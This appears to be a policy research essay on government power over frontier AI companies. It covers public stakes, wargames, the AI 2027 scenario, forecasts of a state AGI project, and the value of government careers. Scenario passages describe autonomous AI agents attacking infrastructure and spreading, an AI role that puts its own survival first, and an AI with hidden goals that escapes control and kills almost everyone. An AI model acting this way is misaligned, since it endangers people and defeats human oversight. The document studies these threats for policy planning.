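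Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that people who run open-weight models on their own computers would also be hard to tax, and they consider the risk that AI superpowers would veto the tax. Canada had a similar problem in June 2025, when President Trump broke off trade talks over its tax on large technology companies' digital services. Canada dropped the tax within days, just before the first payments were due. By the test of decisiveness, the US government prevailed over Canada's, even though Canada had the legal right to collect the tax.

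### Proposals for public shares in AI companies

Governments could also own part of the AI companies. Korinek and Lockwood favor this as a form of insurance. The shares should become very valuable if AI replaces workers, just as tax revenue from wages falls. If AI disappoints, the shares are worth little, but people still have their wages.

In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed the largest such plan, the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. AI companies with annual sales of more than $200 million would pay a one-time tax of 50 percent in stock, according to Roll Call (2026). A public fund would hold the shares and use the income for education, health care, housing and payments to citizens. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, published by his Senate office, Sanders argues that the public should share in wealth that comes from a public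 resource.

The fund would pay out 5 percent a year, or about $350 billion, which is roughly one-twentieth of annual federal spending. Paying every American $1,000 would use nearly all of this, leaving little for health care or housing unless the fund grew. A payment of that size would help but couldn't replace most people's wages.

President Trump has shown interest in a smaller public stake than the 50% Sanders wants. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump planned to discuss public shares with AI companies and had already taken government stakes in Intel and IBM, but that no legal mechanism existed for the AI plan. Vice President JD Vance said Trump would rather give people a share in advance than pay them cash later, according to *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* and related coverage in Tom's Hardware.

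Soon afterwards, OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested that every leading American AI company, including his own, contribute 5 percent of its shares to a fund like Alaska's. At OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, its contribution would be worth about $42.6 billion, or roughly $125 for each American. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks in July as very preliminary.

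None of these plans seems close to becoming law. The Center Square reported in June that Sanders's bill had no number, committee or cosponsors, and that Trump's 2025 order to plan a national wealth fund had produced no fund. In October, Cameron's *Silicon Valley Socialism* (2026) still described the AI wealth fund as an idea in circulation. The Democrats' victory in November improves the bill's chances, but Sanders will have to reintroduce it when the new Congress meets in January, and Trump could veto it.

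Public opinion may help proposals for public ownership of AI companies. *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a survey in which 69 percent supported making AI companies give half their stock to a public fund. Support could shrink in a real campaign, because people often like a plan that promises them money until they hear the arguments against it. Semafor's *Debatable* found both supporters and sceptics in the Senate. Mike Rounds, a Republican, worried that the government would be tied to one company and then discover that another had a better product.

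### Whether shares bring control or dependence

The size of a government's stake in a company is a poor guide to how much control it has. In August 2025, the US government acquired about 10 percent of Intel but got no board seat and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. In US Steel, it holds a "golden share" that gives it no claim on profits but lets the president veto decisions such as closing plants. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that US Steel dropped a plan that September to stop processing steel at an Illinois mill after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that the government would use the veto.

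The Sanders bill would give the government real control. Newsday reports that a seven-person commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the fund's shares "to block decisions that hurt the American people". With half the votes, the commission could stop almost anything that needs shareholders' approval. Its power would also depend on what kind of stock each company handed over, because some founders hold shares with extra votes.

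The 5 percent stake Altman proposed would give the government little say, and officials already have stronger powers without it. The Commerce Department, for example, took Fable 5 off the market without owning any of Anthropic. The stake could make officials less willing to use such powers. Axios points out that the government would have a vested interest when deciding whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model.

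The financial conflict would be small at first. If a blocked release reduced OpenAI's value by a tenth, the government would lose about $4 billion on its 5 percent stake, which is less than it spends in a day. A similar fall in all the companies in Sanders's fund would cost the government $700 billion. A larger stake gives the government more control over the companies, but also increases what it loses by using that control to restrain them.

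Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, warns that public ownership would give the government a reason never to let AI companies fail. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI might want the government as a shareholder to protect them against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, argue that critics of government shareholdings have overlooked their "civic dividends".

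Voters could come to depend on AI profits too. If every household received a cheque that rose with AI profits, a politician who wanted to slow AI development would be asking millions of people to give up income. The cheques would matter most to people who had lost their jobs to AI.

Norway has reduced this problem for oil by investing its fund entirely abroad, in thousands of companies across many industries. A fall in the oil price reduces what the country can save, but it doesn't wipe out what it has already saved. An American fund that held only AI shares would instead concentrate its savings in one industry. Selling some of those shares each year to buy other assets would make the government less reluctant to regulate AI. But it would also weaken the insurance that Korinek and Lockwood want, because people would own less of the AI industry if that industry ended up earning most of the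 income.

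## Scenario exercises and forecasts

Policy simulations, also known as tabletop exercises or wargames, let people act out the transition before anyone can observe it. Players take the roles of officials, company leaders or even AI systems, and decide what to do as the organisers describe a crisis. The exercises show how informed people reason with little time and poor information, but not how likely the crisis is, because the organisers chose it. If every group of players voted to shut down a data centre, we would learn something about the players and how the organisers described the situation, but much less about what a future president would do.

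RAND runs a large series of these games, mostly for officials and policy analysts. By October 2025, it had run nine AGI crisis scenarios a total of 52 times, according to RAND's Girven. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten games in which an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. The games had 119 participants in total.

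### Officials in a crisis

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four games that RAND ran over two months starting in spring 2025. In each two-hour game, 11 to 14 people played the US president's senior national security advisers. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, and the others were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

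In the first turn, a cyberattack hits vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, and 26 people die in Los Angeles. The players don't know who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, they learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack, have spread around the world and are taking over factories.

In all four games, the players wanted to shut down infected systems and disconnect critical infrastructure. But they didn't know which systems were most vulnerable, or whether anyone could switch off only those. They thought the government was bad at this kind of shutdown and would need help from the companies, some of them foreign, that make and run the systems. Many thought that once the agents had spread, an effective response might be nearly impossible.

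The players also struggled to decide whom to act against. They wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan if China was behind the attack, but if it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. They couldn't easily do both, so a wrong guess in the first week could have ruined the better response.

RAND wrote the second turn in advance and the game stopped after the players made their recommendations, so their decisions could not change the ending. The games are therefore decent evidence that experienced people doubt the US government could currently contain an escaped AI, but they can't show whether the better shutdown plans the players asked for would work.

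In RAND's Two Moonshots scenario, the players first learn that China plans to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then announces that it has passed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks for direct government support.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six games in which players often recommended investment and looser energy regulations. Players also saw opportunities to give AI companies sensitive or even classified data. Those who expected the first country to reach AGI to gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would mean bypassing the government's normal procedures. Players more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China.

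In this scenario, the government gets involved after the company has built its system, and it mostly helps the company. The players had to judge whether the company's claim was true, and they wanted the government to be better at checking such claims. But the company had asked for support, so the game could not test whether the government would prevail over a company that opposed it.

In both scenarios, every player is on the government's side. Nobody represents a company that delays, lobbies Congress or threatens to move its researchers abroad, and the format assumes that the president's advisers will meet and that their advice matters. This suits RAND's purpose of finding gaps in the government's preparations, but it also means the rules give the state a good deal of power from the start.

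An open-weight model makes the government's job harder even under these rules. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes a scenario in which a highly capable open-weight model spreads in the second turn. Players proposed measures to protect infrastructure, ranging from restricting access to the model, which would come too late for copies already downloaded, to simulating attacks on critical systems.

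### Games with companies and AI systems as players

In *Intelligence Rising*, some players represent the American and Chinese governments, while others represent AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. Companies can therefore pursue their own goals, which often conflict with their governments' goals. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin et al., 2025) draws on the experience of people who had run 43 games over four years.

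The organisers found that players repeatedly reached international agreements, but these often proved fragile. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. Governments in these games relied on each other as well as on their power over companies. But the findings come from the organisers' impressions of recurring patterns, so we can't use them to estimate how often a government got its way against a company or an agreement prevented a disaster.

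The AI Futures Project also has someone play the AI. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, recalls playing that role in a game with about a dozen players, including a US president, a chief of staff and one person who represented everyone working on AI safety. Each 30-minute round covered a few months. A roll of the dice decided the AI's values. It wasn't evil, but it would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity if it had to choose.

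A government's role seems to have decided the outcome of two other AI Futures games. In one, the organisers made the US administration more worried about AI, and more competent, than they expect the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI development for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the other, China's government was the worried and competent one, but the American companies behaved roughly as players expected them to in reality, and the AI systems won easily.

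This fits the evidence from chips and export controls, which give the US government much more influence than China's over frontier AI companies. But these were single games, with different players and partly random AI goals. The organisers also made each government determined to act, and whether a real government would be is one of the main uncertainties. The first game is therefore some evidence that the US government could change the outcome if it became alarmed in time, but it is not evidence that this will happen.

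The games probably misrepresent both governments and AI. Adler points out that his plans were worse than a real superintelligence's would be, which made the AI too weak. The other players could also see that someone at the table was playing the AI, and they knew its goals might conflict with theirs. Real officials might trust such a system for months before they had any reason to suspect it.

### Written scenarios

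Scenarios on paper can follow events for longer than a game, but their authors decide what everyone does. Pavel, Ke and colleagues, in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, present eight possible futures for RAND. The degree of centralisation has a large effect on who gains power, as three of the scenarios summarised by Geopolitic.ro (2025) illustrate:

- In "The New '90s", centralised development of AGI strengthens the United States and leaves other countries behind.
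- In "Cold War 2", decentralised development strengthens America's rivals, especially China.
- In "The Corked Bottle", a large-scale AI malfunction leads the world to stop developing AGI.

CFG, a Brussels think tank, built five scenarios for Europe that differ in how fast AI progresses and how concentrated its development is. It warns that power could shift to whoever controls models, chips and data centres, and that this would threaten the EU's sovereignty in particular.

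Concentration is a reasonable focus, but it affects different kinds of state power differently. If one American company developed AGI far ahead of everyone else, the United States would be stronger relative to China, while its government could be weaker relative to that company. This is easy to miss in a scenario where "the United States" is a single actor.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario from the AI Futures Project, treats an AI company and the US government as separate actors. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, uses AI to speed up its research. After China steals one of OpenBrain's models, the US government helps the company with security. Then a whistleblower reveals that OpenBrain's latest model, Agent-4, appears to have goals of its own, and officials join company leaders on a committee that oversees the project.

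The committee has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. In one ending it does, and AI systems eventually kill almost everyone. In the other, it slows down, OpenBrain replaces Agent-4 with safer models, and the president uses the Defense Production Act to move compute from rival companies to OpenBrain. People survive, but a very small group ends up with enormous power.

The US government is therefore decisive in *AI 2027*, but only together with OpenBrain, and only late in the story. When officials join the committee, AI is already doing most of the company's research, and the company knows far more about its models than they do. The officials get the choice only because the whistleblower speaks out.

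The AI Futures Project has since questioned part of this. In its *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), OpenBrain has two strong competitors only a month behind. This is closer to the real industry, and it makes the committee's vote much less powerful, because a pause at OpenBrain would soon put another company in the lead. A government would have to stop all three. The new scenario also departs from the earlier account of how OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4.

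The model the project published in December 2025 put the full automation of coding about three years later than its previous model had. A later date would give governments more time to pass laws and hire experts, which could affect the outcome more than any single vote.

In the *AI 2027* scenario, China pools its companies' chips by mid-2026 at a site with enough power for the world's largest AI cluster. Epoch AI searched satellite images in November and found nothing close to that. Chinese officials did tighten their control over AI companies, but through travel limits and reviews of foreign deals.

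Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's contributors, made a more accurate prediction, that AI would scare people with hacking before it did so with bioterrorism. Mythos's hacking ability did prompt the Trump administration to act in 2026, which supports the view that a frightening capability can lead a government to act.

The scenario and the games are not independent evidence. *AI 2027* drew on roughly 25 tabletop exercises, and the game that Adler played used its speed of AI progress. If *AI 2027* is wrong about how quickly AI will improve, the games will probably be wrong in the same way.

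### The chance of a government-led project

Several people have made confident predictions about a state AGI project. Aschenbrenner, for example, forecast one by 2027 or 2028. In 2025, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, tried to produce a more careful estimate by running a three-hour workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes the workshop.

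The workshop used a threshold called AIR-10, which an AI system meets if it makes leading researchers ten times faster at improving algorithms and designing new kinds of models. To test this, judges could rate the results of one week of work with the system and ten weeks of work without modern AI, not knowing which was which.

The question was how likely it is that the first AIR-10 system "is built and acquired via a USG-led project" ("USG" means the US government), assuming that someone in the United States builds it by the end of 2035. A project counted only if the government decided whether and when to start and stop development, obtained the finished model, and was free to use it.

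The average answer was 34 percent. Participants were very unsure, with an average 90 percent confidence interval from 11 to 61 percent. They divided the probability among five kinds of project and gave reasons for and against each.

| Kind of project | Probability | A reason for it | A reason against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium of several labs | 14% | The government needn't choose a winner | Rival companies may not work well together |
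| Voluntary contract with one company | 9% | The company gets money and perhaps legal protection | Congress may be slow to provide the money |
| Government lab | 4% | The government could ban private AGI research and hire the researchers | Government labs are far behind in compute and talent |
| Nationalisation during development | 4% | A sudden disaster could demand quick action | Officials may not realise what a training run will produce |
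| Legal compulsion of one company | 3% | A military adversary could make a breakthrough | Companies are already trying to build it |

Only 7 of the forecast's 34 percentage points come from the government nationalising a company or compelling it to do the work. A contract is voluntary by definition, and a consortium could be too. Most of the forecast therefore concerns whether the government will want to lead a project that companies are willing to join, and is little evidence of whether the government could overrule them.

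The other 66 percent includes projects with substantial government involvement, so it also should not be read as the chance that companies will be in charge. If the White House received daily reports on a training run and could stop it at any time, but let the company finish and release the model, the workshop would count the project as private. It would also count a project as private if the government acquired the results afterwards, which three participants thought more likely than a government project from the start. Much of what Cheng and Katzke call soft nationalisation falls within this 66 percent.

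The organisers got a higher number from historical data. They classified 35 American innovations and found that the government had led 23 percent of past AI developments, 40 percent of general-purpose technologies, 57 percent of technologies with both civilian and harmful uses, 63 percent of ambitious scientific projects and 78 percent of very expensive projects. Weighting the five categories equally gave an estimate of 59 percent for AIR-10, with an interval from 21 to 88 percent.

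Eight of the eleven participants raised their estimates after seeing these figures, mostly by small amounts. Four thought AIR-10 might arrive within a few years, before a slow government could set up a project. Four also expected the government to prefer a supporting role, for instance because it favoured free markets or lacked expertise. Given how much private money AI companies now have, it seems reasonable to give the record of AI more weight than that of dams or the Moon landing.

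The experts gave an average of 40 percent and the forecasters 28 percent. The experts had between them worked for the Defense Department, the CIA, a national laboratory and the government-facing divisions of AI companies. They may know better what the government can do, or they may overrate institutions they know well. With so few participants, the difference could also be due to chance. The organisers invited 26 people, and 11 took part. People who find a government project plausible may have been more willing to spend three hours discussing one.

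At around the same time, the public forecasting platform Metaculus gave only a 13 percent chance that a "government project" would develop "transformative AI". Its question used a different threshold, so the two numbers can't be compared directly, but the gap suggests that the answer depends a lot on who is asked and how.

Neither question is settled, but events in 2026 have affected some of the workshop's reasoning. One participant thought the government would probably be well aware of progress inside American companies, but officials still know very little about models that companies use only internally. This makes a takeover in the middle of a training run harder to imagine. Three participants thought the political climate ruled out nationalisation. Since then, however, public ownership of AI companies has polled well, and politicians in both parties have discussed government stakes.

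The Foundation for American Innovation predicted that the June executive order would lead to licensing in practice, and this has largely come true. But the foundation gave no probability, and people rarely publicise similar predictions that failed, so this is weak evidence that such forecasts are reliable.

### Forecasting beyond today's governments

Good forecasters have proved their skill mainly on questions that resolve within about a year. Some evidence suggests they can also do well over longer periods, but it comes from questions about things that change slowly. The workshop's organisers acknowledge that government leadership of an AI project doesn't seem to be one of those things.

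Most of these exercises also leave today's state largely intact. RAND sets its games 12 to 18 months ahead and tells players to assume that technology and politics haven't changed much, apart from the crisis itself. The workshop's main question covers only the period until someone builds AIR-10, just as AI research would start to accelerate sharply. In both, a president can still rely on human soldiers, tax revenue from workers and officials who understand the decisions they sign.

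The choice of players may add to this bias. Most of the games and forecasts here were designed by Americans or Europeans who work on AI policy, for audiences that include government officials. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* describes a day-long session in spring 2025 that the Canadian think tank hosted with the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister. The paper recommends that governments act immediately. That may be good advice, but people who gather to discuss what governments should do are unlikely to conclude that governments no longer matter.

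## What government experience gained now would be worth

Someone who joins a ministry or regulator in 2027 could gain knowledge of procedure and law, a security clearance, other people's trust, a post with authority, technical judgement and a record of handling crises. Some of these would lose their value much sooner than others, and some are more vulnerable to AI.

### What an official gains

Knowledge of procedure and law includes which statute an agency can use, who has to sign an order and how to hire someone by next month. It stays useful as long as officials have to act through existing law, as they did when they used export controls against Fable 5. A new statute can make parts of it obsolete, but AI is probably the bigger threat to its value, because most of it is written down and a model can search it and draft an order faster than any official. Unwritten knowledge, such as which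 office will quietly block a proposal, should take longer to replace.

Security clearances have mattered more since Trump's June executive order, because the NSA uses a classified test to decide which models the voluntary review covers. In the United States, an employer has to sponsor a person's clearance, and vetting for top-secret work often takes many months. Someone who leaves cleared work for more than about two years usually needs a new investigation. A president can also revoke clearances, as Trump did in January 2025 for about 50 former officials, most of them from intelligence agencies. If AI systems came to handle most secret material, fewer people would need a clearance, though governments would probably still vet whoever supervised those systems.

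Personal trust lasts as long as the people involved stay in power and on good terms. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* describes how Susie Wiles, as White House chief of staff, spent eight months coordinating the departments working on AI. On November 6, 2026, Trump announced that she was moving to a different role (Phillips, 2026, *Susie Wiles, first female White House chief of staff, to leave role*). Officials whose influence depended on access to Wiles probably lost much of that influence. Personal dislike can also affect policy. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) attributes the June action against Anthropic partly to personality clashes.

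As AI advances, the trust someone earns in government may keep its value better than their knowledge of procedure. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, told Qureshi (2026) in an interview that he expects social skills and judgement in messy situations to become more valuable as AI automates other work.

A post with authority gives an official the most direct power, but the official loses that power on leaving. An official could also lose it while still in the post, by approving whatever an AI system recommends instead of making the decisions.

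Technical judgement includes recognising when a test result is misleading or a company's safety argument is weak. It goes out of date quickly unless officials keep working with current models, which is hard in a job full of meetings. If AI becomes better than people at evaluating other AI, officials will mainly need to judge whether to trust its evaluations.

A record of handling crises can help someone get the next urgent job decades later, but the experience may not suit that job. An official who learned to manage a pandemic over months, for example, may be badly prepared for an AI system that spreads in hours.

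### Whom governments turn to in an emergency

The British government had almost no frontier AI expertise when it decided to act in 2023. According to the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), which later became AISI, the responsible department employed roughly 1,500 civil servants that June but only one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a PhD to join in April. Eleven weeks later, the Taskforce had hired people from DeepMind, Microsoft and several research organisations, with more than 50 years of frontier experience between them. Its second progress report put the total at 150 years after another seven weeks. These totals are flattering, since ten people with five years each make 50, but the Taskforce clearly found experts quickly.

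However, the Taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth, wanted an insider to run it. Its director, Ollie Ilott, had led the prime minister's domestic private office. Earlier, he had run COVID strategy at the Cabinet Office during the pandemic's first year and had managed officials working on Brexit. The Taskforce got most of its technical judgement from outside government, while Ilott brought knowledge of procedure, the trust of the prime minister's office and experience of a crisis.

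A new institution can also promote newcomers quickly. Leung, whose thesis predicted growing state control of AI, joined in October 2023 and was chief technology officer by the following May, according to AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024).

In the United States, technical specialists seem to have mattered less in June 2026. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reports that officials spent about a day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 before they imposed export controls. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and Wiles were among those who met to decide on a response. InternetUA reports that the government's own AI testing centre was not central to the affair. With so little time, an expert who didn't already have access to these senior officials had little chance of changing their minds.

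Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) later relayed a report that three senior officials from the testing centre would move to the White House because of problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

Technical experience can count against a candidate. The administration pushed out Collin Burns, who briefly headed the centre in April, because he had worked at Anthropic, according to Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year*. The Commerce Department said only that it had chosen a different direction (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. That government experience may have helped Fall get the job, but he soon resigned.

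In October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of coordinating AI policy (Duster, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*). Clayton had chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission and served as a federal prosecutor, but his confirmation hearing for the intelligence post was only in July. His appointment suggests that the president's trust and a general record in government can matter more than years of work on AI.

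Governments combined outsiders and insiders in earlier emergencies too. In 1940, President Roosevelt brought in William Knudsen, the president of General Motors, to help organise arms production. That June, the engineer Vannevar Bush persuaded Roosevelt in a short meeting to create a committee for military research. Bush got that access without a long government career, having moved to Washington about a year and a half earlier to run a research foundation. But the army chose a career officer, Leslie Groves, to run the Manhattan Project. Groves had just overseen construction of the Pentagon, and within days he got the project top priority for materials.

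During the pandemic, the venture capitalist Kate Bingham led Britain's Vaccine Taskforce alongside Nick Elliott, an experienced defence procurement official. The American vaccine programme paired Moncef Slaoui, a former pharmaceutical executive, with General Gustave Perna, who had run army logistics.

These are famous successes, so they make the combination look more reliable than it is. Britain's Test and Trace programme also had a former telecoms executive, Dido Harding, as its leader and many private consultants, but a parliamentary committee concluded in 2021 that it had failed to achieve its main objective. The insiders in these cases were also already senior, so their careers are weak evidence of what three years as a junior analyst would be worth. Another general might have managed the Manhattan Project as well as Groves.

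Insiders can also have an effect by choosing which outsiders join the government. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Jason Matheny, an adviser in the Biden White House, used a little-known law to hire outside staff. Knowing the hiring rules let him add several people to the government, but critics saw a conflict of interest because he and the new staff had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major investor in Anthropic.

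### Value under four outcomes

The value of government experience depends on who ends up with power, and it can change sharply after the transition. Each cell gives a rating for the transition, then one for the period after it. The ratings are rough judgements and assume the person still has the clearance, post or contacts in question.

| Part of experience | Governments take command of AI | Governments steer private companies | Companies lead and governments react | AI systems or a small group escape institutional control |
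|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure and law | High / low | High / medium | Medium / low | Medium / none |
| Security clearance | High / medium | Medium / medium | Low / low | Medium / none |
| Trust and networks | High / medium | High / medium | Medium / medium | High / depends on who rules |
| Post with authority | High / medium | High / medium | Low / low | High / none |
| Technical judgement | High / low | High / low | High / low | High / none |
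| Crisis record | High / medium | Medium / low | Medium / low | High / none |

A post with authority is especially valuable if governments steer private companies. In June, a few officials could decide within a day whether millions of people would keep access to a model. But few people ever hold such a post, and fewer hold it when a decision like that comes up. Wiles was present for the June decision but had a different role by December. Someone estimating the value of a government career should therefore multiply the effect of holding such a post by the probability of getting it in time, which is small for most new entrants.

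A government post could matter a great deal during the transition even if governments later lost power. Suppose an official delays a dangerous system for a year and people use that time to prepare better defences. If AI systems take power anyway, the post becomes worthless, but the delay may still have saved lives. If the delay helps prevent the takeover, the world ends up in one of the other scenarios.

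Trust is the one part of government experience that might keep some value after institutions lose control. If AI systems held the power, knowing a former minister would be useless. If a small group of people held it, they might keep listening to advisers they had known for years. The pseudonymous writer nonplus thought a head of government was the most likely leader of such a group, which would make government contacts more useful than business contacts. But this would benefit the adviser and might not help anyone else. Trust could do more good while institutions still have control, if it helped an official persuade colleagues to refuse an illegal order.

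If companies lead, people can still use some of their government experience by working for them. Willison (2026) noticed that Logan Graham, one of the Anthropic employees reported to be meeting the Commerce Department after the June directive, had been a special adviser to a British prime minister. Companies will still need people who understand officials, at least until governments become too weak to interfere with them.

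### Disagreements about timing

In *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Todd argues that people should plan around the years when they can have the most influence. He expects these to be the years just before and after AGI, but thinks important work could continue for a decade or more if progress is slow. He suggests planning five to ten years ahead. Skills, contacts and credentials are somewhat less valuable over that period than over an ordinary 40-year career, because people have less time to use them.

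Todd says people can often move into policy within a year, or in only a couple of months, according to his interview with Qureshi. This is compatible with 80,000 Hours' warning that influence takes a long time to gain, because getting a job in government is much easier than getting authority there.

He also argues that a year of training that makes someone 20 percent more productive makes up for the time it takes after about four or five years. If the person achieves nothing else during the training year, then over T years in total they do 1.2 × (T − 1) years' worth of work at their original productivity, compared with T without the training. These are equal when T is 6. Over five years, the person would be slightly behind, at 4.8 instead of 5. If the training raised productivity by 50 percent, they would break even after three years in total.

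This calculation treats every year as equally important, which Todd doesn't believe. If the fifth year matters as much as five ordinary years, the total is 9 without training and 9.6 with it. Preparation is therefore worth more to someone who expects a crisis later than to someone who expects it next year.

Age and seniority also matter. In Qureshi's summary, Todd thinks a new graduate and a senior official have very different leverage. The official can act if AI progress is very fast, while the graduate may have more to offer if progress is slower and can reasonably prepare for that case.

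*The US AI policy landscape* describes a common plan in which newcomers get into policy, learn how it works, build relationships and then "cash out that career capital" by moving to a more influential job. The plan needs enough time for both jobs. Jack Clark of Anthropic puts the chance that AI research is automated by the end of 2028 at 60 percent. If that happens, many people who start in 2027 would still be in their first job. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, thinks some people can legitimately conclude that they have only one phase of their career left and should use whatever they have already built up.

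Other sceptics think governments will act too late for government experience to matter. The June directive is evidence against the strongest version of this view, though it concerned a finished product and not a secret training run.

People can also influence policy from outside government. Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser for AI, planned to leave in June 2026 to start an institution that would do this, according to *Top Trump AI/Data Center adviser to leave the White House* (Zakrzewski, 2026). But Krishnan had held a senior post and could take his contacts with him, so he would start with a large advantage over someone who had never worked in government.

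Job insecurity makes the timing harder to judge. In 80,000 Hours' *Ask a career advisor*, an adviser tells a US government employee that staying to work on AI policy "could make sense" for someone willing to bet on having an impact, but that nobody should stay in a job that makes them miserable. The adviser suggests think tanks and nonprofits as alternatives. New employees are especially at risk because they usually start on probation, with fewer protections. The Trump administration fired thousands of probationary workers in February 2025. Someone who loses a government job after a year may soon lose their security clearance too, but can still use what they learned about how the agency makes decisions.
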